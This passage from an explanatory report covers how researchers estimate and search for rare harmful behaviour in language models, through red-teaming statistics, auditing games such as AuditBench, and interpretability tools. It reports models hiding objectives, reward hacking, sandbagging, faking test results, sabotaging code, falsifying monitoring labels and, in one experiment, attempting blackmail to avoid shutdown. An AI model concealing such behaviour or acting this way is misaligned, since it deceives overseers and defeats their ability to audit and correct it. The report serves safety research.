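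The estimates also apply only to a stated distribution of queries, and rare events are especially sensitive to it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by the usual measures of distance and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, once the number of queries is large enough. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst risk among unseen queries quite accurately, but they made the seen and unseen sets by randomly dividing 7,725 rewordings of the same 309 requests. If they divided individual rewordings, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both sets, so the test is weak evidence about how well the method would predict risk from new kinds of requests.

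The best results also come from the smallest models. The 800-fold gain is for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and Yang and colleagues explain that checking hundreds of estimates on large models would take too much computing power. Angell and colleagues left out models that reason before answering and conversations of more than one turn. They describe how to extend the same correction across a whole conversation with a simulated user, but have not tried it. The correction would then multiply together one ratio for every token the model writes, so small mismatches between the original and the proposal would accumulate over the long tasks that agents now carry out. The tests on commercial models, by Jones and colleagues and by Eshra and colleagues, used extrapolation and splitting. They covered set sentences, key terms, multiple-choice answers and overlong replies,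 and none checked an estimate for a harmful action as rare as one in a billion.

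## Red-teaming and auditing as directed search

Red-teamers and auditors look for behaviour that nobody has described yet, whereas estimation starts from a known behaviour. Auditing is broader than red-teaming, since auditors look for any hidden or unintended tendency and may study a model's internals and training data as well as its answers. Both groups use what the model has just done to decide what to try next.

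### What feedback adds and what it takes away

Suppose a model fails only when a prompt combines three unusual features, each of which independently appears in one random prompt in 1,000. Random testing would need about a billion prompts to find one with all three. But if the model's answers get slightly worse with each feature, a searcher can find the features one at a time, keeping each in the prompt while looking for the next. That takes about 1,000 prompts per feature, or 3,000 in all. If the model behaves perfectly until all three features are present, the searcher has no partial failures to follow and still needs about a billion prompts.

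A searcher's success rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in real use. Once a red team knows the three features, it can make the model fail on every attempt, although random prompts still trigger the fault only once in a billion. The automated attack on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 likewise showed that harmful answers exist, but it didn't measure how many users will see one. The $3/n$ bound doesn't apply to an unsuccessful search, because the searcher didn't draw the attempts at random from real use.

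After a red team finds a fault, it can still estimate how often the fault occurs by importance sampling. Its inferences about the faults it hasn't found depend partly on how quickly a search stops turning up new ones.

### The cost of the next bug

The best measurements of this come from software testing. Fuzzing means running a program on vast numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs to see which make it crash. Google has fuzzed its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines, and by 2020 had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser alone. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. Both fuzzers keep any input that reaches new parts of the program and alter it further, so they search with feedback.

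To estimate the effect of adding machines, the researchers rescaled their recordings, treating six hours on one machine as 45 minutes on eight. Crashes that one machine took almost six hours to find would take 512 machines less than a minute. But each doubling of the number of machines added only about as many new bugs as the doubling before. The returns were even lower for some programs. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

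Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model. If $p_i$ is the chance that one random input triggers bug $i$, the expected number of different bugs found after $n$ inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose each input has a 1/2 chance of triggering one bug, a 1/4 chance of triggering the next, a 1/8 chance of triggering the one after that, and so on. A thousand inputs will then find about 10 bugs and a million about 20, because each doubling of effort finds roughly one more. This pattern depends on bugs varying widely in rarity. If they were all equally rare, or only one remained, doubling the effort would at first nearly double the expected number found. The formula describes fuzzers that don't learn from feedback, so the researchers offer it as an explanation for the two fuzzers they tested, not a proof.

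They give an example in which Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, tries 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. (The paper also says that an attacker with five million machines would have a chance of about 15% or less of finding one. But five bugs per hundredfold increase is 0.75 of a bug per doubling, so the chance should be nearer one half.)

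Slow discovery supports the third premise, that inspection falls behind, less strongly than it seems to, because the bugs that remain also get rarer. In the example with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the bugs still undiscovered after $n$ random inputs have a combined probability of about $1.4/n$, which shrinks as fast as the $3/n$ bound. Slow discovery is therefore a problem for a developer who wants a complete list of faults, but not for one who only wants ordinary users to meet few of them. It is also a problem if someone is attacking the system, since an attacker who finds a rare bug can trigger it at will.

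The exponential increase in effort also assumes that testers keep using the same method. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners to comment on their findings, several replied that the answer was to build better fuzzers. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners, pointed out that better feedback and better ways of altering inputs can reduce the effort needed to find the same bug by orders of magnitude.

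For language models, the closest result to this law so far comes from Jones and colleagues, who found that the riskiest query's score rises by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. But this score measures how dangerous the worst query is, not how many separate faults the model has. A closer counterpart would plot the number of distinct causes of failure that a red team has found against the logarithm of its effort, for models of several sizes. A steeper line for larger models would mean that they have more faults at each level of rarity, as the second premise requires.

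### Estimating what a search has missed

In Böhme and Falk's formula, bugs correspond to species and inputs to the animals an ecologist catches. Statisticians can estimate how much of a population a sample has missed, and two of their methods suit red-teaming.

The Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the types that have turned up exactly once. Let $f_1$ be their number after $n$ attempts. A type with probability $p_i$ turns up exactly once with probability $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so

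$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the $n$th attempt reveals a failure type that the previous $n-1$ did not. If 12 of 1,000 attempts each revealed a type that appeared only once, the next attempt has about a 1.2% chance of revealing a new one. This estimate is rough, since the count could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. It also gives only the combined probability of the unseen types, not their number. There could be 12 types that each occur once in 1,000 attempts, or 12,000 that each occur once in a million.

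The estimator assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same process, but human red teams rarely work that way. If a team finds a failure and then tries variations of it, it will see that type many times, so few types will appear only once and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if the team instead drops each subject after its first success, because nearly every type will then appear only once. Automated red teams can avoid both problems by starting every run afresh and counting each run as one attempt. The result still depends on how failures are divided into types, and it applies only to further attempts by the same red team, not to attempts by the public.

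Capture–recapture estimates the number of failures instead. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many of the next catch already have marks. Two red teams can do the same by comparing lists. If the first finds 60 failures, the second finds 50 and 30 are on both lists, then the first team had already found 60% of what the second team found. If that is also its share of all failures, the total is

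$$\hat{N} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

The teams have found 80 of an estimated 100 different failures, so about 20 remain. If both teams had found only three of the same failures, the estimate would be 1,000, of which they would have found 107. That estimate would be very uncertain, since one more shared failure would lower it to 750 and one fewer would raise it to 1,500.

The estimate will be too low if the two teams tend to find the same failures. Suppose a model has 1,000 failures, of which 30 are so obvious that any team finds them. The first team also finds 30 of the other 970, and the second finds 20. Those two smaller sets will probably overlap by one failure at most, so the teams' full lists will share 30 or 31 and the estimate will be about 100, a tenth of the true number. Teams that use the same tools are likely to produce this kind of underestimate. If the teams divide the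 subjects between them, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. Both estimators omit failures that neither team's methods could produce.

### Auditing games

A more direct check is to hide a known failure in a model and see whether auditors find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in the Anthropic paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a secret aim and not to reveal it. The aim was reward hacking, which is getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. Four teams investigated the model without being told the aim, and three discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another exercise, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability.

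Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%. Collecting more data is difficult because an auditor who repeats the game remembers the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an attempt to replace the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective of Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early guesses. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another program combine their findings.

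If each run has a 13% chance of success, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time. If the researchers pooled more than four runs, either the runs tended to miss the same things or the program that combined them rejected some correct answers.

A second Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed and tested the first agent on the same game, which may have inflated the results.

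### Fifty-six models with a secret

AuditBench is a larger version of the same idea. Sheshadri and colleagues made versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each one of 14 behaviours to hide. For example, one version flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally.

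The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Demonstration-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These models then showed the behaviour themselves when told they were PRISM-4.

In their announcement of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and demonstration-trained ones on about 9%. The team therefore used two methods to train the models not to confess. An automated red team extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated the rewritten answers. In Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), they also learned to avoid the original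 confessions. KTO worked better, and in the models first announced it cut confessions to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for demonstration-trained ones. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team did 16 runs per model with each tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

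Three of the tools are unusual ways of prompting. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues text outside any conversation. Each comes in a plain version and a scaffolded one, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results together.

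| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The training method mattered as much as the auditing tool. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with supervised concealment and 22.2% of the time on demonstration-trained models with KTO. On the latter group, which was the hardest to audit, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

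Scaffolded text completion leads because of its results on the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of those with supervised concealment and 82.6% of those with KTO, but averaged only about 31% on the demonstration-trained models. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's odd habits may well write something similar when asked to continue a text. In that case the tool is recovering training data more than detecting the behaviour, and a fault that arose by accident would have no such documents to recover.

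The same division may explain a conflict between the two sets of experiments. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were essential for winning the game run by Marks and colleagues. In AuditBench, tools that read or alter internal activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised concealment. They made little difference on demonstration-trained models, and after KTO they did slightly worse than chat. Marks and colleagues also used synthetic documents, so their game may have suited these tools.

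### Why useful tools did not always help

The team also tested each tool without the agent by giving its output directly to a model and asking for ten guesses. Separately, they checked whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test did not improve the agent's audits, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. An agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models.

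Other tools distracted the agent. It could read summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations from the automated auditor Petri, which had already run 106 standard scenarios, most of them about high-stakes sabotage, three times on each model. With these summaries, the agent identified the model that agrees with users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries asked the model only about a third as many questions themselves. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because steered models often reported faults they did not have.

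Sometimes the agent saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. It is easier to recognise that evidence fits a known behaviour than to think of the behaviour in the first place. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. In another case, the summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

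Evidence could help a lot when it showed the agent what to test. The model that praises Anthropic researchers behaves normally with everyone else, so ordinary chat rarely exposes the favouritism. When user sampling had the demonstration-trained version write the user's part, it generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs.

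### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what an audit should find, which they don't know in an ordinary audit. They can therefore compare tools fairly and show that an auditor misses things. If an auditor finds only 58% of planted behaviours, researchers cannot assume that it will find every natural one.

The success rates are unlikely to carry over to real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones that training has spread more widely. But models aren't trained to conceal ordinary faults when questioned, which could make some of those faults easier to find. The agent also had ten guesses and the information that there was a behaviour to find, whereas a real auditor must decide whether anything is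 wrong at all. Because the benchmark includes no sound models, it can't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in one.

The planted behaviours weren't rare in this report's sense either. Flattery appears in ordinary answers, and the other behaviours are common once the right subject comes up. An auditor therefore has to think of the subject but doesn't have to sample a million responses to see the behaviour.

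AuditBench also contained an accidental fault. The team scanned 11,060 audit transcripts from its first set of models for behaviour it hadn't planted, and found that some models continued past the end of their answers and invented a reply from the user. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost always with KTO models. The cause was a bug in the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged answers fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

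The scan flagged other unplanned behaviours, but the team couldn't reliably reproduce them. They appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 further answers, and the team suggests that they may be accidents of sampling rather than real side effects of training. That is a sensible reading for most purposes, but a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers would look the same, so an audit can find rare behaviour and dismiss it.

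Automated auditors have found natural behaviour in commercial models. Anthropic says its agent surfaced the "spiritual bliss" state described in its Claude 4 report. In July 2026, Anthropic presented four case studies in which models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI or coached whistleblowers. Nobody knows what share of all such behaviour these finds represent. Capture–recapture could give a first estimate if independent auditors examined the same model and published full lists of what they found. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models, which shows that rivals can at least arrange the access.

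### Clean results and deliberate deception

In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Buck Shlegeris considers "schemers", his term for models that deliberately try to defeat their developers' safety measures. He thinks red-teaming might prove that a model is a schemer, because a planned series of incriminating acts would be hard to explain away, but he doubts it can show that a model is not one.

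His example begins with a developer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is a schemer. The developer wants a procedure that would block 95% of schemers and only 10% of other models. A schemer then passes 5% of the time and a sound model 90% of the time, so a pass is 18 times as likely if the model is sound. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and Shlegeris rounds it to 20. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by it:

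$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times 20 = 80$$

At odds of 80 to 1, the probability that the model is a schemer is about 1.2%. A test that gives the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of model multiplies the odds by only $0.9/0.1 = 9$. That brings them to 36 to 1, or a probability of 2.7%, which is more than twice the target. Shlegeris thinks that red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2, which would leave a probability of 11%, and that even a factor of 10 would be very hard to achieve.

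A model could pass its tests and still cause harm in real use. It could behave differently when tested, or misbehave so rarely that the tests would probably miss it, even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. Suppose a developer can run a million tests, the model will answer a billion real queries, and it causes harm once in ten million queries. The tests would have a 90% chance of finding no harm, so a clean result would favour a harmless model over this one by a Bayes factor of only 1.1. Yet this model would cause harm about 100 times in real use.

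The results of a harder search are also difficult to interpret. With enough effort, a red team can make almost any current model do something bad, so a bad answer may show only that the model is easy to confuse. If the team finds nothing, the developer has to ask whether the team would have caught a scheming model. If it finds something mildly suspicious, nobody knows how much of that behaviour to expect from a sound model. Shlegeris adds that developers will find it hard to commit in advance to one interpretation of such results, so they can choose whichever is convenient.

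The AuditBench figures allow a rough check of his guess. If an auditor finds a hidden behaviour with probability $s$ and never reports one in a model that has none, a clean audit gives a Bayes factor of $1/(1-s)$ in favour of the model having none. The table applies this to a developer whose starting probability is 20%.

| Auditor's success rate | Bayes factor of a clean audit | Probability left |
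|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (average on the hardest models) | 1.3 | 16% |
| 35.5% (chat alone) | 1.6 | 14% |
| 58.0% (best tool, all models) | 2.4 | 10% |
| 86.6% (best tool, easiest models) | 7.5 | 3% |

The best tool's factor is close to Shlegeris's factor of 2. Real auditors sometimes flag models that have nothing wrong with them, so these factors are somewhat too high. But the planted behaviours were mostly habits, such as flattery, rather than plans, and a scheming model could be easier or harder to catch.

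### Replies and better auditors

The target of 20 depends on the starting probability. A developer with good reason to start at 2% would need a factor of less than 2 to reach the same 1.2%. As with flight software, most of the assurance would then come from whatever justified the 2%.

Several weak tests can also combine into a strong one. Two tests with a factor of 9 each would have a combined factor of 81 and leave a probability of 0.3%, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could pass both. A conversation and an examination of the training data would make a better pair than two sets of conversations.

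A third reply, which Shlegeris grants, is that schemers may be clumsy. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result applies to open sabotage. An auditor that misses more than half of all saboteurs could also catch three out of three. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor catches 95% of saboteurs, researchers would need 59 catches in a row, and AuditBench has 56 models.

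Shlegeris still recommends red-teaming, but alongside measures that limit what a schemer could do, with about three times as much effort going into those measures if time is short. They also cover part of what red-teaming misses. If a model has only a few chances to cause a catastrophe, it can't hold out for one chance in ten million, and the developer can watch those few occasions closely.

Auditors are also improving. Supplying prompts in batches raised the same small model's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, and pooling runs tripled the success rate in Marks and colleagues' game. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools. Automation may also speed up repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that automated researchers reduced ten known kinds of failure.

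The two methods of concealment in AuditBench suggest a limit to this progress. AuditBench used an automated red team to extract confessions and then trained the models on the results. The models on which this training worked best were also the hardest to audit. A developer who trains a model on whatever auditors find could unintentionally make it harder to audit too. The next clean audit would then be weaker evidence, unless the auditors had kept some of their methods out of the training.

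## Interpretability as a search inside the model

An auditor who only questions a model has to find an input that triggers a hidden behaviour, and there are far too many inputs to try. By contrast, a model with 8 billion parameters has fewer parameters than there are two-token inputs from a vocabulary of 100,000, and its response to any input depends on those parameters. If researchers could interpret them, they could look for a harmful mechanism without having to trigger it. Many different attacks suppress the same refusal direction, which gives some reason to hope that there are few enough mechanisms to interpret.

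*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. This is a demanding standard, and researchers who could make such predictions would have little need for red-teaming. To meet it, researchers have to break the network into parts, work out what each part does and test whether they are right. The parts may be unfamiliar. For example, one small network learned to do clock arithmetic (in which 9 + 5 = 2) with Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect.

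### More features than dimensions

The obvious parts of a network are its neurons, units that each output a single number. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons don't match concepts one to one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. It does this by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others.

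A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but for a huge number of nearly perpendicular ones. For two random directions, the chance that their cosine similarity is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ random directions there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below one as long as

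$$N^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2} < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N < e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

If the expected number of bad pairs is below one, at least one arrangement must have none. The activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in the refusal experiments have 5,120 dimensions. With a tolerance of 0.1, that leaves room for at least 360,000 directions. Doubling the width squares the number, to about 130 billion. (This is how many would fit. Nobody knows how many features a model uses.)

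The overlaps cause interference. If $k$ features are active at equal strength in random directions, a reading along the direction of an inactive feature will typically be off by about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of that strength. In 5,120 dimensions, 25 active features cause an error of about 7%, but 1,000 cause an error of 44%. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time, and researchers can use that fact to separate the features.

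### Sparse dictionaries and rare features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation $a$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 a + b_1), \qquad \hat{a} = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_2$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise the average over many tokens of

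$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises activity, so the network learns to describe each activation with few features. The columns of $W_2$ have a fixed length because the network could otherwise shrink $f$ and stretch the columns to compensate. The result is a dictionary of unlabelled directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a person or a model then labels a direction by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and noting what they have in common. A label that fits those inputs well may still fail on different data.

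This procedure is worst at finding rare features. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens will appear about ten times in ten billion training tokens. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and learning it would lower the loss by $s$ each time, it lowers the average loss by $ps$. At equal $s$, learning a feature that occurs once in 1,000 tokens lowers the average loss a million times as much as learning one that occurs once in a billion. If the dictionary has limited room, training will fill it with finer descriptions of common things.

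Larger dictionaries help, but slowly. If features are distributed roughly as words are, so that the $k$th most common is $1/k$ as frequent as the most common, a dictionary has to be ten times as large to reach features ten times as rare. Researchers at Anthropic saw a pattern of this kind in 2024, when they trained dictionaries of several sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be before it was likely to include a matching feature. Even the largest dictionary lacked features for some places that the model could name when asked.

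Researchers can train a dictionary on text in which a rare subject is common, much as importance sampling makes a rare event common, but they have to know which subject to choose. Rare behaviour also need not come from a rare feature. A model's refusal direction is active on every ordinary harmful request, and the model may answer one in 10,000 only because the direction was slightly too weak that time. The dictionary that OpenAI used to study emergent misalignment contained the toxic persona feature. Missing rare features matters most for something like a backdoor, whose trigger may have its own feature that is almost never active.

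### What the dictionary leaves out

Even on common text, the rebuilt activation $\hat{a}$ differs from the real one. Engels and colleagues examined this error in 2024 and found that larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same passages as smaller ones. Part of the error also didn't behave like a collection of features that a larger dictionary could learn. Some of what a model computes may therefore not take the form that a sparse autoencoder assumes.

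Researchers have since lowered their hopes for the method. In July 2025, the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to the summary published with the interview, sparse autoencoders were the field's biggest bet and haven't lived up to initial expectations, while much simpler probes have done surprisingly well. Newer methods are meant to translate activations into words without building a dictionary first.

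### Why probes are easier than inventories

A probe tests for one named property, much like looking up a name in the telephone directory from the first section. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, fit a direction $w$ that separates them, and flag any new activation $a$ for which $w \cdot a$ exceeds a threshold. They don't need to know what else the activation contains, so the number of other features hardly matters.

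A probe may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use. It also raises false alarms, which outnumber the real cases when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one answer in a million is deceptive, and a probe catches 99% of deceptive answers but also flags 1% of honest ones. For every deceptive answer it catches, it will flag about 10,000 honest ones. The probe therefore can't be used to judge whether an answer is deceptive, but it is still useful as a filter, because a slower check then has to cover only about a hundredth of the answers.

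To list every feature, researchers need a dictionary that includes the rare ones and a way to know when it is complete. They cannot infer completeness from a low reconstruction error or a large dictionary. Even a complete list would not show that the model has no harmful mechanism, because a mechanism consists of features acting together. A dictionary of 2.1 million features has about 2.2 trillion pairs, and a harmful plan might combine several features that are harmless on their own.

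### Proving a negative

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model could fake its answers more easily than its internal computation. In May 2025 he publicly argued against this view. He accepted that behavioural tests can't rule out deception, but objected that interpretability can't either, and that people were holding only the tests to that standard. To show that a model has no deceptive mechanism, researchers must be sure they would have found one. If they understand 90% of the model, a deceptive mechanism could be in the other 10%, and the same is true of whatever remains at 99% or 99.99%.

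In the July interview, Nanda told Wiblin that people shouldn't expect any field of safety to make them confident that a model won't deceive them. He still thought "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", and wanted several imperfect methods to back each other up.

Researchers can also misinterpret a mechanism they have found. Nanda's example was a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. But the edit may have left the old fact in place and added a stronger signal for "Rome". If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model could answer "Rome". Nanda thinks that much research on making models forget dangerous knowledge has the same flaw, since it suppresses the knowledge without removing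 it. A developer could therefore believe that a harmful mechanism was gone when it had only been suppressed.

Reading only some of a model's concepts can still be useful, even if it cannot prove a negative. Wiblin's summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help. Taken literally, that is an 81% chance of detecting a given concept at a given moment. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive. Suppose also that a deceptive model would have a telltale concept active when the developer looks. If the tool raises no false alarms, finding nothing reduces the 20% to about 4.5%, which is better than most of the audits in AuditBench could offer. But tools disproportionately miss rare concepts. If the tool detects only 20% of the concepts that are as rare as the telltale one, finding nothing reduces the probability only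 to about 17%.

A more ambitious reply is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. They would replace each activation with its reconstruction, so that a mechanism hidden in the residue could have no effect. This would currently reduce performance too much, because the model also uses the residue for useful work. A hidden mechanism could also survive in the reconstruction itself. A feature labelled "legal documents" might also respond to something else, and the exact strengths of many well-understood features could together carry information not covered by any of their labels.

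### Words a model is ready to produce

The strongest recent evidence for partial reading comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of small changes. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, they calculate how a small change in it would alter the final layer at that token and at every later one, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

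$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its usual effect on the final layer, and the model's output matrix turns that estimate into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The few highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to express a concept from whatever the model is about to write in one particular text.

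When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions with a hidden intermediate step, swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens therefore finds concepts that the model uses, which an ordinary probe cannot show.

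The lens covers a small share of the activity, but that share has a large effect. In the layers where the lens works, typically about 25 of its directions are active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would. The researchers built their own representations of various concepts and split each into the part that the lens can express, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to swap in a different one. The new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time when they used the small part and 5% of the time when they used the rest.

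This result is encouraging for the lens, but it suggests that explained variance is a poor measure of understanding. If 7% of the variance can contain most of what determines an answer, a dictionary that explains 90% of the variance could still miss what determines a harmful answer.

Some computation also bypasses the concepts that the lens detects. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When the team removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a wide band of layers, the model scored near zero on questions that need a hidden intermediate step, but did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions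 and on judging the sentiment of a text. The team concludes that well-practised computations don't need these representations, and warns that a misaligned habit might not need them either if training had reinforced it enough.

### Signs of misbehaviour on ordinary prompts

In the most interesting tests for rare behaviour, the lens found signs of a disposition before the model acted on it. One test used a model that Marks and colleagues trained for their auditing game. The model secretly tries to please the reward models used to score it. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the start of its answers and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words even for neutral prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the secret aim. An auditor with this tool would not have needed to guess which subject triggers the behaviour.

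Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. When the researchers began the model's answers to 40 ordinary coding requests with the word "I", words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared near the top of the lens's list. These words appeared even when the model had no test to cheat on. But the lens showed no sign of trouble on requests unrelated to code, so an auditor who tried only those would have wrongly cleared the model. In both cases, the researchers also knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect when they chose which words to count.

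In a third experiment, the team changed the model's internal state to expose behaviour that ordinary testing had missed. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns it is about to be shut down and has the means to blackmail the executive responsible. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71% of them its reasoning identified the situation as a test. The researchers then removed the lens directions for words like "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After this change, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. This shows that the absence of blackmail in the original runs depended partly on evaluation awareness. It doesn't show how often the unaltered model would attempt blackmail in real use, because the researchers made the behaviour more common and didn't correct for that, as importance sampling does.

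These results don't show whether reading a model's internals can keep up as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues tried the swaps on three models, but they measured how much of the activity the lens accounts for mainly in Sonnet 4.5, and they say they don't know how the set of expressible concepts changes with model size. The lens also returns single tokens without any structure. A reader who sees "prompt" and "injection" in a list has to connect the words, and a plan whose main idea has no one-word name may not appear clearly at all. The researchers recommend using the lens alongside other tools and don't call it sufficient for monitoring.

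### Descriptions in ordinary English

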